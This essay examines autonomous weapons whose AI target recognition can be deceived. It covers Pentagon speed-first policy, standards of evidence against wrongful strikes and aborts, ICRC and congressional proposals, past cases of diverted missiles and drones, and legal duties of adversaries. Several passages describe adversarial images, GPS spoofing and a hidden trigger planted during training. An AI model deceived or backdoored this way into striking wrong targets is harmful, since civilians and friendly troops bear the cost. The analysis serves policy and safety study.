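In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders began to count delay as a danger, although they meant delay in adopting weapons, not in firing them. In a 9 January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

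The memorandum sets no standard for how well a weapon must resist either kind of adversarial attack, but it does affect who might demand one. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must remove obstacles to rapid fielding, and he created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could perhaps waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, although the memorandum doesn't mention the directive. The performance measures that Hegseth ordered cover deployment speed, use and effect on the mission, but not wrongful strikes or aborts that an enemy causes.

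Hegseth also wants developers to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". That is a sensible answer to the Excalibur problem, because an army that can change its software in four weeks may stay ahead of an enemy who needs six. But every update changes the software that testers examined, so evidence that an enemy could not make last month's version strike a truck may not hold for this month's.

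Hegseth signed a second memorandum on 28 September, covering weapons that bring down drones. It requires the officials who approve these weapons to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). According to ExecutiveGov, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the task force that runs the counter-drone effort. Legal reviews should take ten days, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

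Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, which told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections themselves concern which lawyers handle the reviews.

Both memoranda are about the speed of adoption and approval. The September memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons, and it does not authorise "compromises to public or Service member safety", according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. A soldier with an unidentified drone overhead therefore has no new permission to shoot.

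The September memorandum could still affect the evidence in practice. It requires approvers to issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and to use test results that another service has already accepted. Reusing results makes sense for a part that behaves the same everywhere, but it is riskier for resistance to attack, because an enemy at one base may have methods that testers at another never tried. An operator-supervised counter-drone gun that protects a base against saturation attacks may already be exempt from senior review under the directive, so a faster safety review would speed up one of its remaining checks.

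Military planners have applied a similar argument to combat decisions. In targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, the Pentagon predicts that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also adds material on reducing civilian harm and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

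### Whose risk counts

Critics reply that protecting one's own troops does not justify a weaker standard for civilians. The rule above weighs danger to troops against danger to civilians, so a large enough danger to the platoon lowers the certainty the munition needs before it strikes something that may be a village truck. This makes the soldiers safer by shifting risk to villagers who were never asked.

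In 2005 Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israel's fight against terrorism, ranked a state's duty to protect its own soldiers above its duty to protect civilians who are not under its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer rejected that ranking in 2009, arguing that soldiers should take the same care around the other side's civilians as they would around their own. On their view, an army may not respond to a jammed munition by making the next one less cautious, because that would shift risk from its soldiers to civilians.

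The law favours civilians but allows some trade-offs between their safety and that of soldiers. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm, with no exception for attacks that save soldiers. But many states interpret "feasible" to allow for military considerations, including the safety of their own forces. On that reading, an army need not accept unlimited losses to make a civilian slightly safer.

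People who want a strong standard against denial can accept most of the reply, because they are asking for a second demanding standard and need not weaken the one against wrongful strikes. An army could, for instance, never let the munition strike an object whose probability of being a radar is below 0.90, however large D is. With D at 50, the munition would then hold fire on objects with probabilities between 0.66 and 0.90, and some real radars would survive as a result. Better sensors or more resistance to jamming could let the munition hit some of those radars without adding to the danger in the village.

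The floor also has a practical advantage. The rule assumes that p is the true probability, but the munition has only its software's score, which an adversarial attack can make wrong. If the threshold is 0.66, an enemy who wants the munition to dive on a village truck only has to raise the truck's score that far. A commander who lowers the threshold because failing to strike is dangerous therefore needs more evidence that the munition resists attacks meant to cause wrongful strikes.

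The reply is much weaker when a weapon's failure to fire endangers civilians too. If the battery at Dhahran had been guarding a city, holding fire would have exposed residents rather than soldiers, and the deaths being weighed against each other would all have been civilian. The case for a demanding standard against attacks that stop a weapon from firing is probably strongest for the air defence of cities.

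## The case for restricting use because no test evidence is enough

People who hold a third view doubt the assumption, shared by both positions so far, that testers can find out with enough effort what an enemy could make a munition do. If nobody can show that the enemy is unable to make the radar munition dive on a village truck, developers cannot meet a rule that demands very strong evidence on that point, and officials in a hurry will probably accept something weaker. These critics would rather limit where, when and against what an army may use the munition, so that there is less for a deceived munition to hit.

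### From a misread school bus to human control

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, cite experiments in which small changes to images made software mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to alter the light falling on a real stop sign, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit sign. Amoroso and his colleagues argue that an enemy with similar equipment might cause friendly fire or unlawful strikes.

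Engineers can patch most software flaws once they know about them, but Amoroso and colleagues argued in 2022 that no patch existed for this kind of manipulation, because it exploits weaknesses inherent in deep learning, the method behind most image recognition. Much of the argument depends on that claim. If they are right, developers can retrain the munition's software against every disguise that testers find, and still nobody will know how many others remain.

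A human operator would never mistake a bus for an ostrich because of such small changes to an image. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a person to act as the "fail-safe" and to make every decision about whether to target human beings. They argue that even if autonomous weapons one day make fewer mistakes than competent soldiers, the weapons could still make disastrous errors that a person would have avoided.

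That reply is incomplete. If a munition killed fewer civilians in total, counting the strikes that enemies induced, then more civilians would die if a human operator were required, however strange the munition's remaining errors looked. A better reply is that nobody can know the total in advance, because testers measure the error rate before the enemy has studied the weapon. The Excalibur shell's record in Ukraine suggests how fast such a figure can go out of date.

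### Accidents that testing cannot remove

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, favoured human control for reasons of safety alone. He leaves law and ethics aside and assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions. His argument rests on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident", a failure that is bound to happen sooner or later in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts can interact in more ways than anyone can check, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Better design, testing and training make such accidents rarer, but Scharre thinks they are inevitable over a long enough period.

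Arithmetic supports the case for restriction even when no enemy is attacking the system. Suppose a munition's true rate is one wrongful strike in a thousand sorties, the upper limit that 2,995 test sorties without a wrongful strike would support. An army that launched 10,000 of them should expect about ten wrongful strikes, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000.

Competition makes this worse because an enemy can deliberately create the combinations of conditions that would otherwise cause an accident only by chance. Each side also keeps changing its equipment to beat the other's, so a weapon in war will face combinations that no tester tried. Scharre lists hacking and enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour, alongside ordinary malfunctions, as possible causes of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

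How bad a failure gets depends on what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a system could do before a person can correct it. Suppose an autonomous launcher fires a missile every thirty seconds at the wrong targets. If a supervisor needs two minutes to notice and stop it, it will fire about four missiles first. If nobody can reach the launcher, it will fire all twenty it carries.

The radar munition has only one warhead, so the damage it can do depends on how many are launched together. An army that launches munitions one at a time and checks each result can ground the rest after the first mistake, but fifty launched together may all make the same mistake.

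Scharre thinks armed forces could probably already use some of these weapons lawfully against military vehicles, or in places without civilians, such as under the sea, if they restrict the operation enough in time and space. In other settings, he would have them weigh the risk against the disadvantages of keeping a person in control, and combine people and machines wherever possible.

### The Red Cross position

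The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and watches over the law of war, set out its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. According to Amoroso and colleagues, it would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict all others by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation of use, and would require effective human supervision with the means to intervene in time and switch the weapon off. It repeated the call for two prohibitions, with restrictions on the rest, on 21 November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

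The reach of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on whether "unpredictable" covers behaviour under attack. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an attack can abruptly make a system unpredictable even when its users understand it well. If the word covers such behaviour, the ban might apply to every weapon that relies on deep learning to recognise targets, at least until its makers can show that it resists attack. A government that wanted to keep its weapons would then argue about the test evidence that this position regards as inadequate. If the word covers only normal conditions, the ban does little about induced engagements.

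### What each limit removes

The proposals come down to four main limits, and each would stop some induced engagements of the radar munition and not others.

| Limit | Induced engagements it removes | Induced engagements it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No targeting of people | Software takes a villager for a fighter and strikes | Strikes on occupied trucks and houses, or on a person whom the software takes for equipment |
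| Only objects that are military by nature | Enemy plants signs of military use on a house or a car | Strikes on a truck that scores as a radar, on dummies and on friendly vehicles |
| Bounded area and duration | Enemy lures the munition to something far away, or hours later | Strikes on anything inside the box, or near it if the enemy falsifies the munition's position |
| Human check on each target | Disguises that fool software but not people | Decoys and false pictures that fool both, and approvals without a real look |

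An object is military by nature if it is military in itself, like a tank or an air-defence radar. A house becomes a military objective only through what people do with it, for instance when soldiers fire from its windows. Software would have to infer that use from clues an enemy can fake. Limiting the weapon to objects that are military by nature removes the need for that inference. But the limit protects friendly soldiers much less than civilians, because a friendly platoon's vehicles are military by nature too.

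The ban on targeting people would protect the platoon's soldiers on foot, but only when the software recognises them as people. The ICRC's reasons for the ban are ethical and legal, and resistance to deception is at most a side benefit. A munition that may attack only radars must still distinguish them from everything else its camera picks up, so an attack that makes the software classify a truck as a radar works as well as before.

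Limits on area and time reduce what a deceived munition can reach. Suppose civilian trucks cross the search box at random, on average one every twenty minutes. A munition that searches for forty minutes has an 86% chance of meeting at least one (1 − e⁻²), and one that searches for ten minutes has a 39% chance (1 − e⁻⁰·⁵). The shorter flight also gives the enemy less time to react. But these figures assume that trucks arrive by chance, and an enemy who wants the munition to hit one, either to discredit the army that launched it or to save the targeted radar, will try to make sure that a truck is there.

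A human check is the strongest of the four against the disguises in the school-bus experiments. It helps much less when the operator and the software rely on the same false information, and armies build dummy radars to fool people as well as machines. Amoroso and colleagues accept that an enemy can also attack software that only advises an operator.

Software that explains its choices might help the operator spot a problem, but an attacker can tamper with the explanation too. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which software still identified a truck in a slightly altered picture, but its explanation pointed only to the clouds behind the truck. An operator who relied on such explanations might reject a correct identification. If an attacker managed the reverse, the operator might accept a wrong identification because the explanation looked sensible.

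Operators also get tired and hurried. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision of fast automated systems becomes "rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions, because people tend to trust the machine and have too little time to question it.

In July 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives proposed a partial remedy, a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack gets the software to accept a village truck as a target in half of all attempts, and that an operator watching the same video approves eight in ten of those. The attack then succeeds 40% of the time. If the commander must also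 ask a scout on a nearby ridge, who wrongly agrees one time in ten, it succeeds 4% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1). The improvement depends on the scout seeing something that the enemy has not altered, so a non-AI source that looks at the same dummy from the same angle adds very little.

Every human check leads to more aborts. The radar munition has no working radio link in its last minutes, so either a person would have to pick out the particular radar before launch, which is no use if the radar then drives away, or the munition would have to abort whenever it lost the link. If it aborted on losing the link, an enemy with a good jammer could stop nearly all of these munitions. People who favour this limit therefore accept more induced aborts than those who would only set uneven standards of evidence.

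Many who favour restrictions make an exception for air defence. Amoroso and colleagues write that purely defensive systems aimed at equipment, such as Israel's Iron Dome, are not controversial, because they react faster than people can and protect inhabited areas. The House bill likewise exempts missile defence. These exceptions answer the objection about cities under missile attack, but they also remove the human check from the kind of weapon that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

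### Where the rules stand

No treaty yet imposes these limits specifically on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, agreed at a conference in Geneva to spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, A News reports.

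UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the effort failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

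On 10 June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which contains the first rules on autonomous weapons that the committee has tried to write into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control", give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. The defence department would have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

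The draft is much less restrictive than the ICRC's position. Published accounts of it mention no ban on targeting people and no limits on area or duration, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09 that still lacks a clear definition.

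The draft's approach to evidence is closer to the other two positions. It would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

These provisions may never become law. The full Senate never debated the bill because a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version that month. Staff began merging the two texts in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a final version, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and it seems not to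 have appeared by 4 December. The incident repository probably has the best chance of surviving, because the House bill contains a similar reporting programme for AI failures.

### Evidence that the limits hold

People who prefer to set standards of evidence can reply that a limit on use adds another claim to the assurance argument. The claim that a munition never strikes outside its permitted area needs evidence just as the claim that it never strikes a truck does, and an enemy will attack whichever is weaker. If the munition finds its position from satellite signals, an enemy who spoofs them can shift that area by a kilometre, onto a village.

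The reply is right, but some limits are much easier to support than others. Restrictions on types of target depend on the recognition software, which the enemy is trying to deceive, so they are only as reliable as that software. A time limit needs little more than a clock. To enforce an area limit, the munition can carry inertial sensors, which measure its own movements and use no outside signal that an enemy could fake from a distance. Their error grows during the flight, but engineers can measure how fast. If it grew by 10 metres a minute, the computed position could be 400 metres wrong after forty minutes, and the commander would have to draw the edge of the permitted area at least 400 metres short of the nearest house.

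Testers can collect evidence on the human check too, by showing operators deceptive pictures under time pressure and counting how many they approve. Outsiders would find it harder to collect evidence once the weapon is in service, because a human decision leaves no visible trace and a government could alter the software after an inspection. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, has proposed that each weapon automatically record how its operators took part in every engagement, and that a treaty body be able to request the records if it suspects a breach. Such records could show that somebody pressed a button, but probably not whether the picture on the screen was accurate.

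Before launching, the commander would also need good reason to believe that no villager will drive into the box in the next forty minutes, and no test of the munition can supply that.

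## Does a weapon that misses or aborts do no harm?

The case for tolerating aborts assumes that a stopped munition does little harm beyond leaving its target standing. But armed forces were defeating guided weapons long before those weapons used machine learning, and several of the defeated weapons went on to hit something else.

### What the missiles hit instead

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group. An Exocet flies towards an area and then uses its own radar to find a ship there. The British ships fired chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that gives the radar something else to follow. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1983), the UK Parliament's official record, the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" but locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship at the edge of their search area. Twelve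 of the crew died and ten of the twelve helicopters on board were lost, according to the self-published history *Atlantic Conveyor*.

The member of parliament had asked how the British deflected the missiles from Hermes, and the minister did not quite say that chaff had done it. The Ministry of Defence was more definite in a secret paper it sent to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher a week after the attack, which said that chaff from the frigate HMS Ambuscade had lured the missiles away from the ship. The chaff probably worked, although a missile can also fail to find a warship without being decoyed.

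Either way, the missiles lost their intended target and went on searching. The denial then became something close to an induced engagement, because the weapons selected a ship that nobody had aimed them at. Argentina had little to regret, since an official despatch in The Gazette records that the ship, the Atlantic Conveyor, was carrying helicopters and materials for a forward airstrip. But the missiles could not detect what the ship was carrying, and a hospital ship in the same position might also have been hit.

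The closest precedent for the radar munition came on 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. A Yugoslav radar locked on to a NATO jet, and the pilot fired a HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals. Somebody then switched the radar off. The missile "strayed from its target and unintentionally landed in Bulgaria", a NATO spokesman said in CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. It wrecked a house three miles from the centre of Sofia. The house was empty and nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*.

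Analysts told the newspaper that Yugoslav forces might have deliberately provoked the shot near the border and then turned the radar off. NATO was still investigating, and a crew that turned off its radar only to protect itself would have produced the same result. Without a signal to follow, the analysts said, the missile, which had no way of stopping early, would have flown to the end of its range.

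In the third case, a weapon fired at a false target. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was sailing two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The Jarrett's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, was set to fire automatically. When the Missouri launched chaff, the Phalanx fired a burst at it. About four rounds hit the Missouri and one went through a guest berth, causing no casualties, according to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*.

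The department says the burst happened during a real attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile and calls it a malfunction. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, during a false alarm that began when another ship saw smoke from a burning oil well. In that account, the gun locked on to the chaff because nobody had set it to ignore chaff. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, flares and chaff had confused the Silkworm, which passed close behind the Missouri before a British destroyer shot it down.

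The Phalanx case matters here because the gun selected a harmless object and its rounds still hit a friendly ship behind it. No enemy induced the gun to fire, though, and it did not miss or abort. Striking a dummy radar in an empty field wastes only a munition if nobody is in or near the line of fire.

### Drones over the Baltic states

In 2026 Ukraine repeatedly sent long-range drones against Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and some came down in NATO countries. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes three that did so within about 48 hours in March. One crashed in the Varena district of Lithuania after flying over Belarus. Another detonated in the Krāslava region of Latvia, roughly ten minutes after radar picked it up. The third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the port Ukraine was attacking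 that night. The head of Estonia's armed forces said with "fairly high confidence" that it had carried explosives. The strike hurt nobody, and the plant kept running.

Several drones also crashed in Finland that month, and in May one came down by an oil storage site in Rezekne, Latvia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). On 18 October a drone damaged a moving car in Lithuania's Pasvalys district without injuring the person inside, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). On the night of 10 to 11 November at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, and one of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026)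 reported no injuries.

Nobody seems to have died in these incidents, but they did political damage. Latvia's prime minister, Evika Silina, announced her resignation on 14 May, after the Rezekne crash had split her coalition. Baltic officials told the Kyiv Independent that more such crashes could erode public support for Ukraine. A force that diverts a weapon into a third country can therefore benefit even when the weapon lands in an empty area.

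The cause is disputed. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia redirects the drones "on purpose" with electronic warfare. After a NATO jet shot one down over Estonia on 19 May, the Estonian military said that the drone had flown amid heavy Russian GPS jamming and spoofing (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). But drones would also go astray if Russia were jamming only to protect its ports and did not care where they went. Some of the targets lay up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, and Military Times notes that small navigation errors grow over such distances even without enemy interference. In October, Ukraine said only that Russian electronic warfare may have diverted the drone that hit the car. Russia blames the Baltic states, accusing them of opening their airspace to Ukrainian drones, which they deny.

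The same crash could therefore belong in either category. If jamming merely made a drone lose its way, the crash is a denial that also diverted the weapon. If Russian operators fed it false positions to steer it to a chosen place, they came close to using it as their own weapon. An observer at the crash site usually cannot tell which happened.

These weapons are also imperfect evidence about AI. The Exocet, the HARM and the Phalanx of those years used no machine learning, and officials and analysts mostly blame the drones' satellite navigation, not recognition software. Software that navigates by camera might have kept some of the drones on course. But recognition software also lets a weapon keep looking for targets after losing the first one, as the Exocets did, and it doesn't change what happens to a warhead already in the air.

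A defeated weapon's range depends mostly on its remaining fuel or battery charge. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour with four hours of fuel left could come down up to 600 kilometres away. A loitering munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour with ten minutes of battery left could travel about 17 kilometres. That is probably why long-range drones turn up in other countries while defeated short-range munitions fall near the front, where few reporters see them.

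### Four ways to stop

A weapon that aborts can end its flight in four main ways, which make different demands on its designers.

| After the abort, the weapon | What the design needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys itself in the air | A trigger that works when the link and the recognition software do not | Fragments fall on whoever is below |
| Flies back | Spare battery, navigation that survives the jamming, a safe way to land a live warhead | It comes down short, or lands armed among its own side |
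| Loiters | Spare battery and an empty place to circle | The battery runs out and the weapon must still come down |
| Comes down as a dud | A fuze that makes the warhead safe again | Somebody finds it, or the wreck starts a fire |

Self-destruction works well over the sea or an empty hill. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired at two friendly jets in December 2024, its first missile destroyed one of them, but the second "deactivated before impact", according to The Washington Times (2025). An abort in flight can thus prevent a wrongful strike even after the decision to fire. Over a village, self-destruction would replace one large explosion at an unknown spot with debris falling on a roughly known one, which is usually better but can still cause harm.

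The drone that the NATO jet shot down over Estonia fell into a swampy area. Authorities warned residents not to touch any debris, since nobody had yet recovered the wreck (Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026)). A self-destructing weapon would need a charge strong enough to break up the warhead as well as the airframe, or it would also leave debris that is unsafe to touch.

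A munition that must be able to return has less time to search. Suppose the radar munition has an hour of battery and the hill is fifteen minutes away. It can search for 45 minutes if it never comes back, but only 30 if it must always keep enough battery to return. It must also find its way home through the jamming that made it abort, and soldiers have to be willing to approach it when it lands.

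Loitering makes sense when the obstacle may be temporary, for example when a civilian truck has stopped beside the radar. But it only postpones the decision, so a munition that loiters also needs one of the other three endings.

A weapon that doesn't explode is safe only if its fuze returns to a safe state when the weapon aborts its attack, and stays safe through the crash and for years afterwards. Most fuze requirements, however, concern the period before launch. Even with a safe fuze, a crashing weapon's mass and fuel can do damage. Some analysts have concluded that the Exocet warheads probably never exploded inside the Atlantic Conveyor, and that fire destroyed the ship.

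Designers could also combine these methods. Before launch, the commander might mark a disposal point on empty ground, where the munition would dive with its warhead disarmed if it had to abort. It would have to navigate there without GPS. If its inertial sensors were off by 400 metres, as in the earlier example, the point would have to be more than 400 metres from both the village and the platoon. That is possible on the example's map, but a town may have no such place.

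### Duties of the side that defeats the weapon

So far the army that launched the weapon has been responsible for where it lands. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2024), Kwik examines when some of that responsibility passes to an enemy who interfered with the weapon. The sunglasses in the title carry a pattern that makes an AI system misread the soldier wearing them. Kwik calls the weapon's owner the deployer and the person behind the countermeasure the adversary.

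The law is usually read in the adversary's favour. Ruses such as camouflage, decoys and jamming are lawful unless they break some other rule, and if one makes a bomb miss, the strike is still an attack by whoever dropped the bomb. The deployer must therefore anticipate countermeasures and protect civilians from the results. But Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and many lawyers now include non-violent acts that have violent consequences, such as a cyber-attack that causes an explosion. On that reading, an adversarial pattern that makes a weapon fire on a house could itself be an attack.

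This matters because the duties to verify targets and to cancel attacks bind only the attacker. Someone who is only defending must still take constant care to spare civilians and distinguish them from military targets, but need not weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Kwik warns that if each side can plausibly say the other was the attacker, neither might carry out the attacker's duties.

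Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law of armed conflict by a group of experts, someone who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the degree and for the time that they control it. Someone who interferes without taking full control becomes responsible if they intend the weapon to hit targets of their choice, strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will become indiscriminate, they may breach the general duty of care, but the attacker's duties seem to stay with the deployer. William Boothby, a British expert on weapons law, similarly does not treat a defender as an attacker if they divert an attack from its target without choosing a new one, which he calls a "parry".

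Kwik goes further and argues that foreseeable harm should be enough. A deployer often cannot detect this kind of interference until the weapon has gone wrong, he reasons, so if the adversary owes civilians nothing more, nobody can protect them. The answer then depends on what the adversary is trying to do.

| What the adversary wants the weapon to do | Does the adversary take on an attacker's duties? |
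|---|---|
| Strike its own side | Yes, including a duty to weigh the harm to civilians nearby |
| Strike civilians | Yes, and the act is unlawful in any case |
| Waste its shots on anything at all | Yes, if the adversary can foresee death, injury or damage |
| Become less accurate in general | It depends on how foreseeable the harm is |
| Overlook real targets | Probably not, unless the loss of military capacity itself counts as an attack |

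The deployer keeps its own duties in every case. Even if an adversary recklessly sends a weapon towards a market, the deployer must monitor its systems, make them resistant to interference and intervene when they endanger civilians.

The diversion cases cause trouble for the last row. Kwik thinks that causing a weapon to overlook targets adds little risk for civilians because it makes the weapon less violent. That is true of a gun turret, which does nothing when it fails to recognise a soldier, but a munition in the air has to come down, and the adversary who blinds it has some influence over where. Kwik's example of general inaccuracy fits this case better. He notes that smoke may send a guided munition into a field or a populated area, and the person who releases the smoke has little control over which. So for flying weapons, the test of foreseeable harm should probably apply to denial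 too.

On that test, the answer can change over time. Kwik writes only about countermeasures specific to AI, so applying his test to GPS jamming is an extension. If it applies, a Russian jamming crew in early March could have said it had no reason to expect drones in Lithuania. By November, after months of crashes and public apologies, the same crew could hardly say so. It would then have to consider feasible alternatives, such as shooting the drones down over empty land.

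The obvious objection is that a defender may have only seconds to act. A crew that sees a drone approaching a refinery full of workers has no time to study a population map, and a rule that made the crew hesitate would put those workers at risk. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), in the same journal, treats sending an incoming missile back towards the enemy as an attack by the defender, and handles the conflict between the defender's duties by interpreting what is "feasible" in the circumstances. It also discusses defenders who redirect a missile onto people under their own control. Neither case fits the diversions into neighbouring countries well, because people in Latvia or Bulgaria are neither the enemy nor under the defender's control.

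Kwik concedes that his framework needs evidence of what the adversary knew, which outsiders rarely have. He suggests inferring it from the interference itself. For example, a hidden trigger planted in the software during training gives the adversary so much control over when and how the weapon fails that they almost certainly intended the result. Usually only the deployer can examine the weapon's data to identify the interference, so he wants deployers to keep proper records. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, a response to his wider project, points out that the issue already arises in practice, because electronic warfare is making missiles miss in Ukraine.

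### Counting where denied weapons land

The danger from an aborted munition depends on where it falls. As a rough calculation, suppose that it explodes on the ground and endangers everyone within 25 metres, an area of about 2,000 square metres, and that people are spread evenly and out of doors. In countryside with ten people per square kilometre, fifty crashes would endanger one person on average. In a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, each crash would endanger about four.

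Suppose an army accepts at most one wrongful strike in a thousand sorties, and also accepts that the enemy will stop six munitions in ten. If one stopped munition in fifty hit somebody, aborts alone would cause twelve wrongful strikes in a thousand sorties (0.6 × 0.02 × 1,000), twelve times the limit. Even if nothing else went wrong, the army could stay within its limit only if at most one stopped munition in 600 hit anyone. With these numbers, that would require a countryside with fewer than one inhabitant per square kilometre, or a warhead that is reliably disarmed on the way down. Anyone who wants to tolerate frequent aborts but very few wrongful strikes therefore needs good evidence about what happens after an abort.

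By the formula for clean sorties, about 1,800 recorded crashes without harm would be needed to show, from crashes alone, a rate of harm below one in 600. The incidents in Finland and the Baltic states are far too few, and they are also unrepresentative. Neighbouring countries report the drones that reach them, but independent observers do not count most of those that fall inside Russia or Ukraine. On 1 September Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border. One entered the country and another turned back, and neither crashed there, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. Russian air defences reportedly intercepted 38 across the neighbouring region. The most important information is where those 38 came down and what they hit.

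Official counts give little detail. A British minister told Parliament that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria during the Kosovo campaign, that NATO had admitted to five, and that none had injured anyone (Hansard, 1999). The answer omits how many had been jammed, decoyed or left without a signal, and how many missiles NATO had fired near the border. Identifying a weapon can be hard even on the day of the incident. In August 2026, LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'* described the drone as Russian in the headline and probably Ukrainian in the text. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that after a drone crossed into Latvia on 27 November, the country's military did not say where it had come from or whether anybody had destroyed it.

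A useful record would list every weapon that failed to strike, including those that landed harmlessly. Each entry would give where the weapon lost its target, the probable cause, where it came down, whether the warhead exploded, and who or what was nearby. Armies would have to sort the entries by weapon type and place, since they can learn little about a loitering munition from a HARM that flies to the end of its range, or about a suburb from a result on open steppe.

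Before a war, testers could fly munitions with inert warheads over an instrumented range, jam them at different points in flight, and map where they fall. Commanders could then use the map before launch to see whether a jammed munition might hit a nearby village or platoon, provided that the munition they launch behaves like those tested.

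## Is it easier to stop a weapon than to make it strike the wrong target?

An enemy who wants the radar munition to fail can use almost any error, but one who wants it to dive on a village truck needs a particular error. This suggests that stopping a weapon is easier than misdirecting it. If so, developers can meet a strict standard against induced engagements fairly easily, because few attackers could cause one anyway. If the two are about equally easy, the standard is harder to meet and matters more.

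### How software turns a picture into a target

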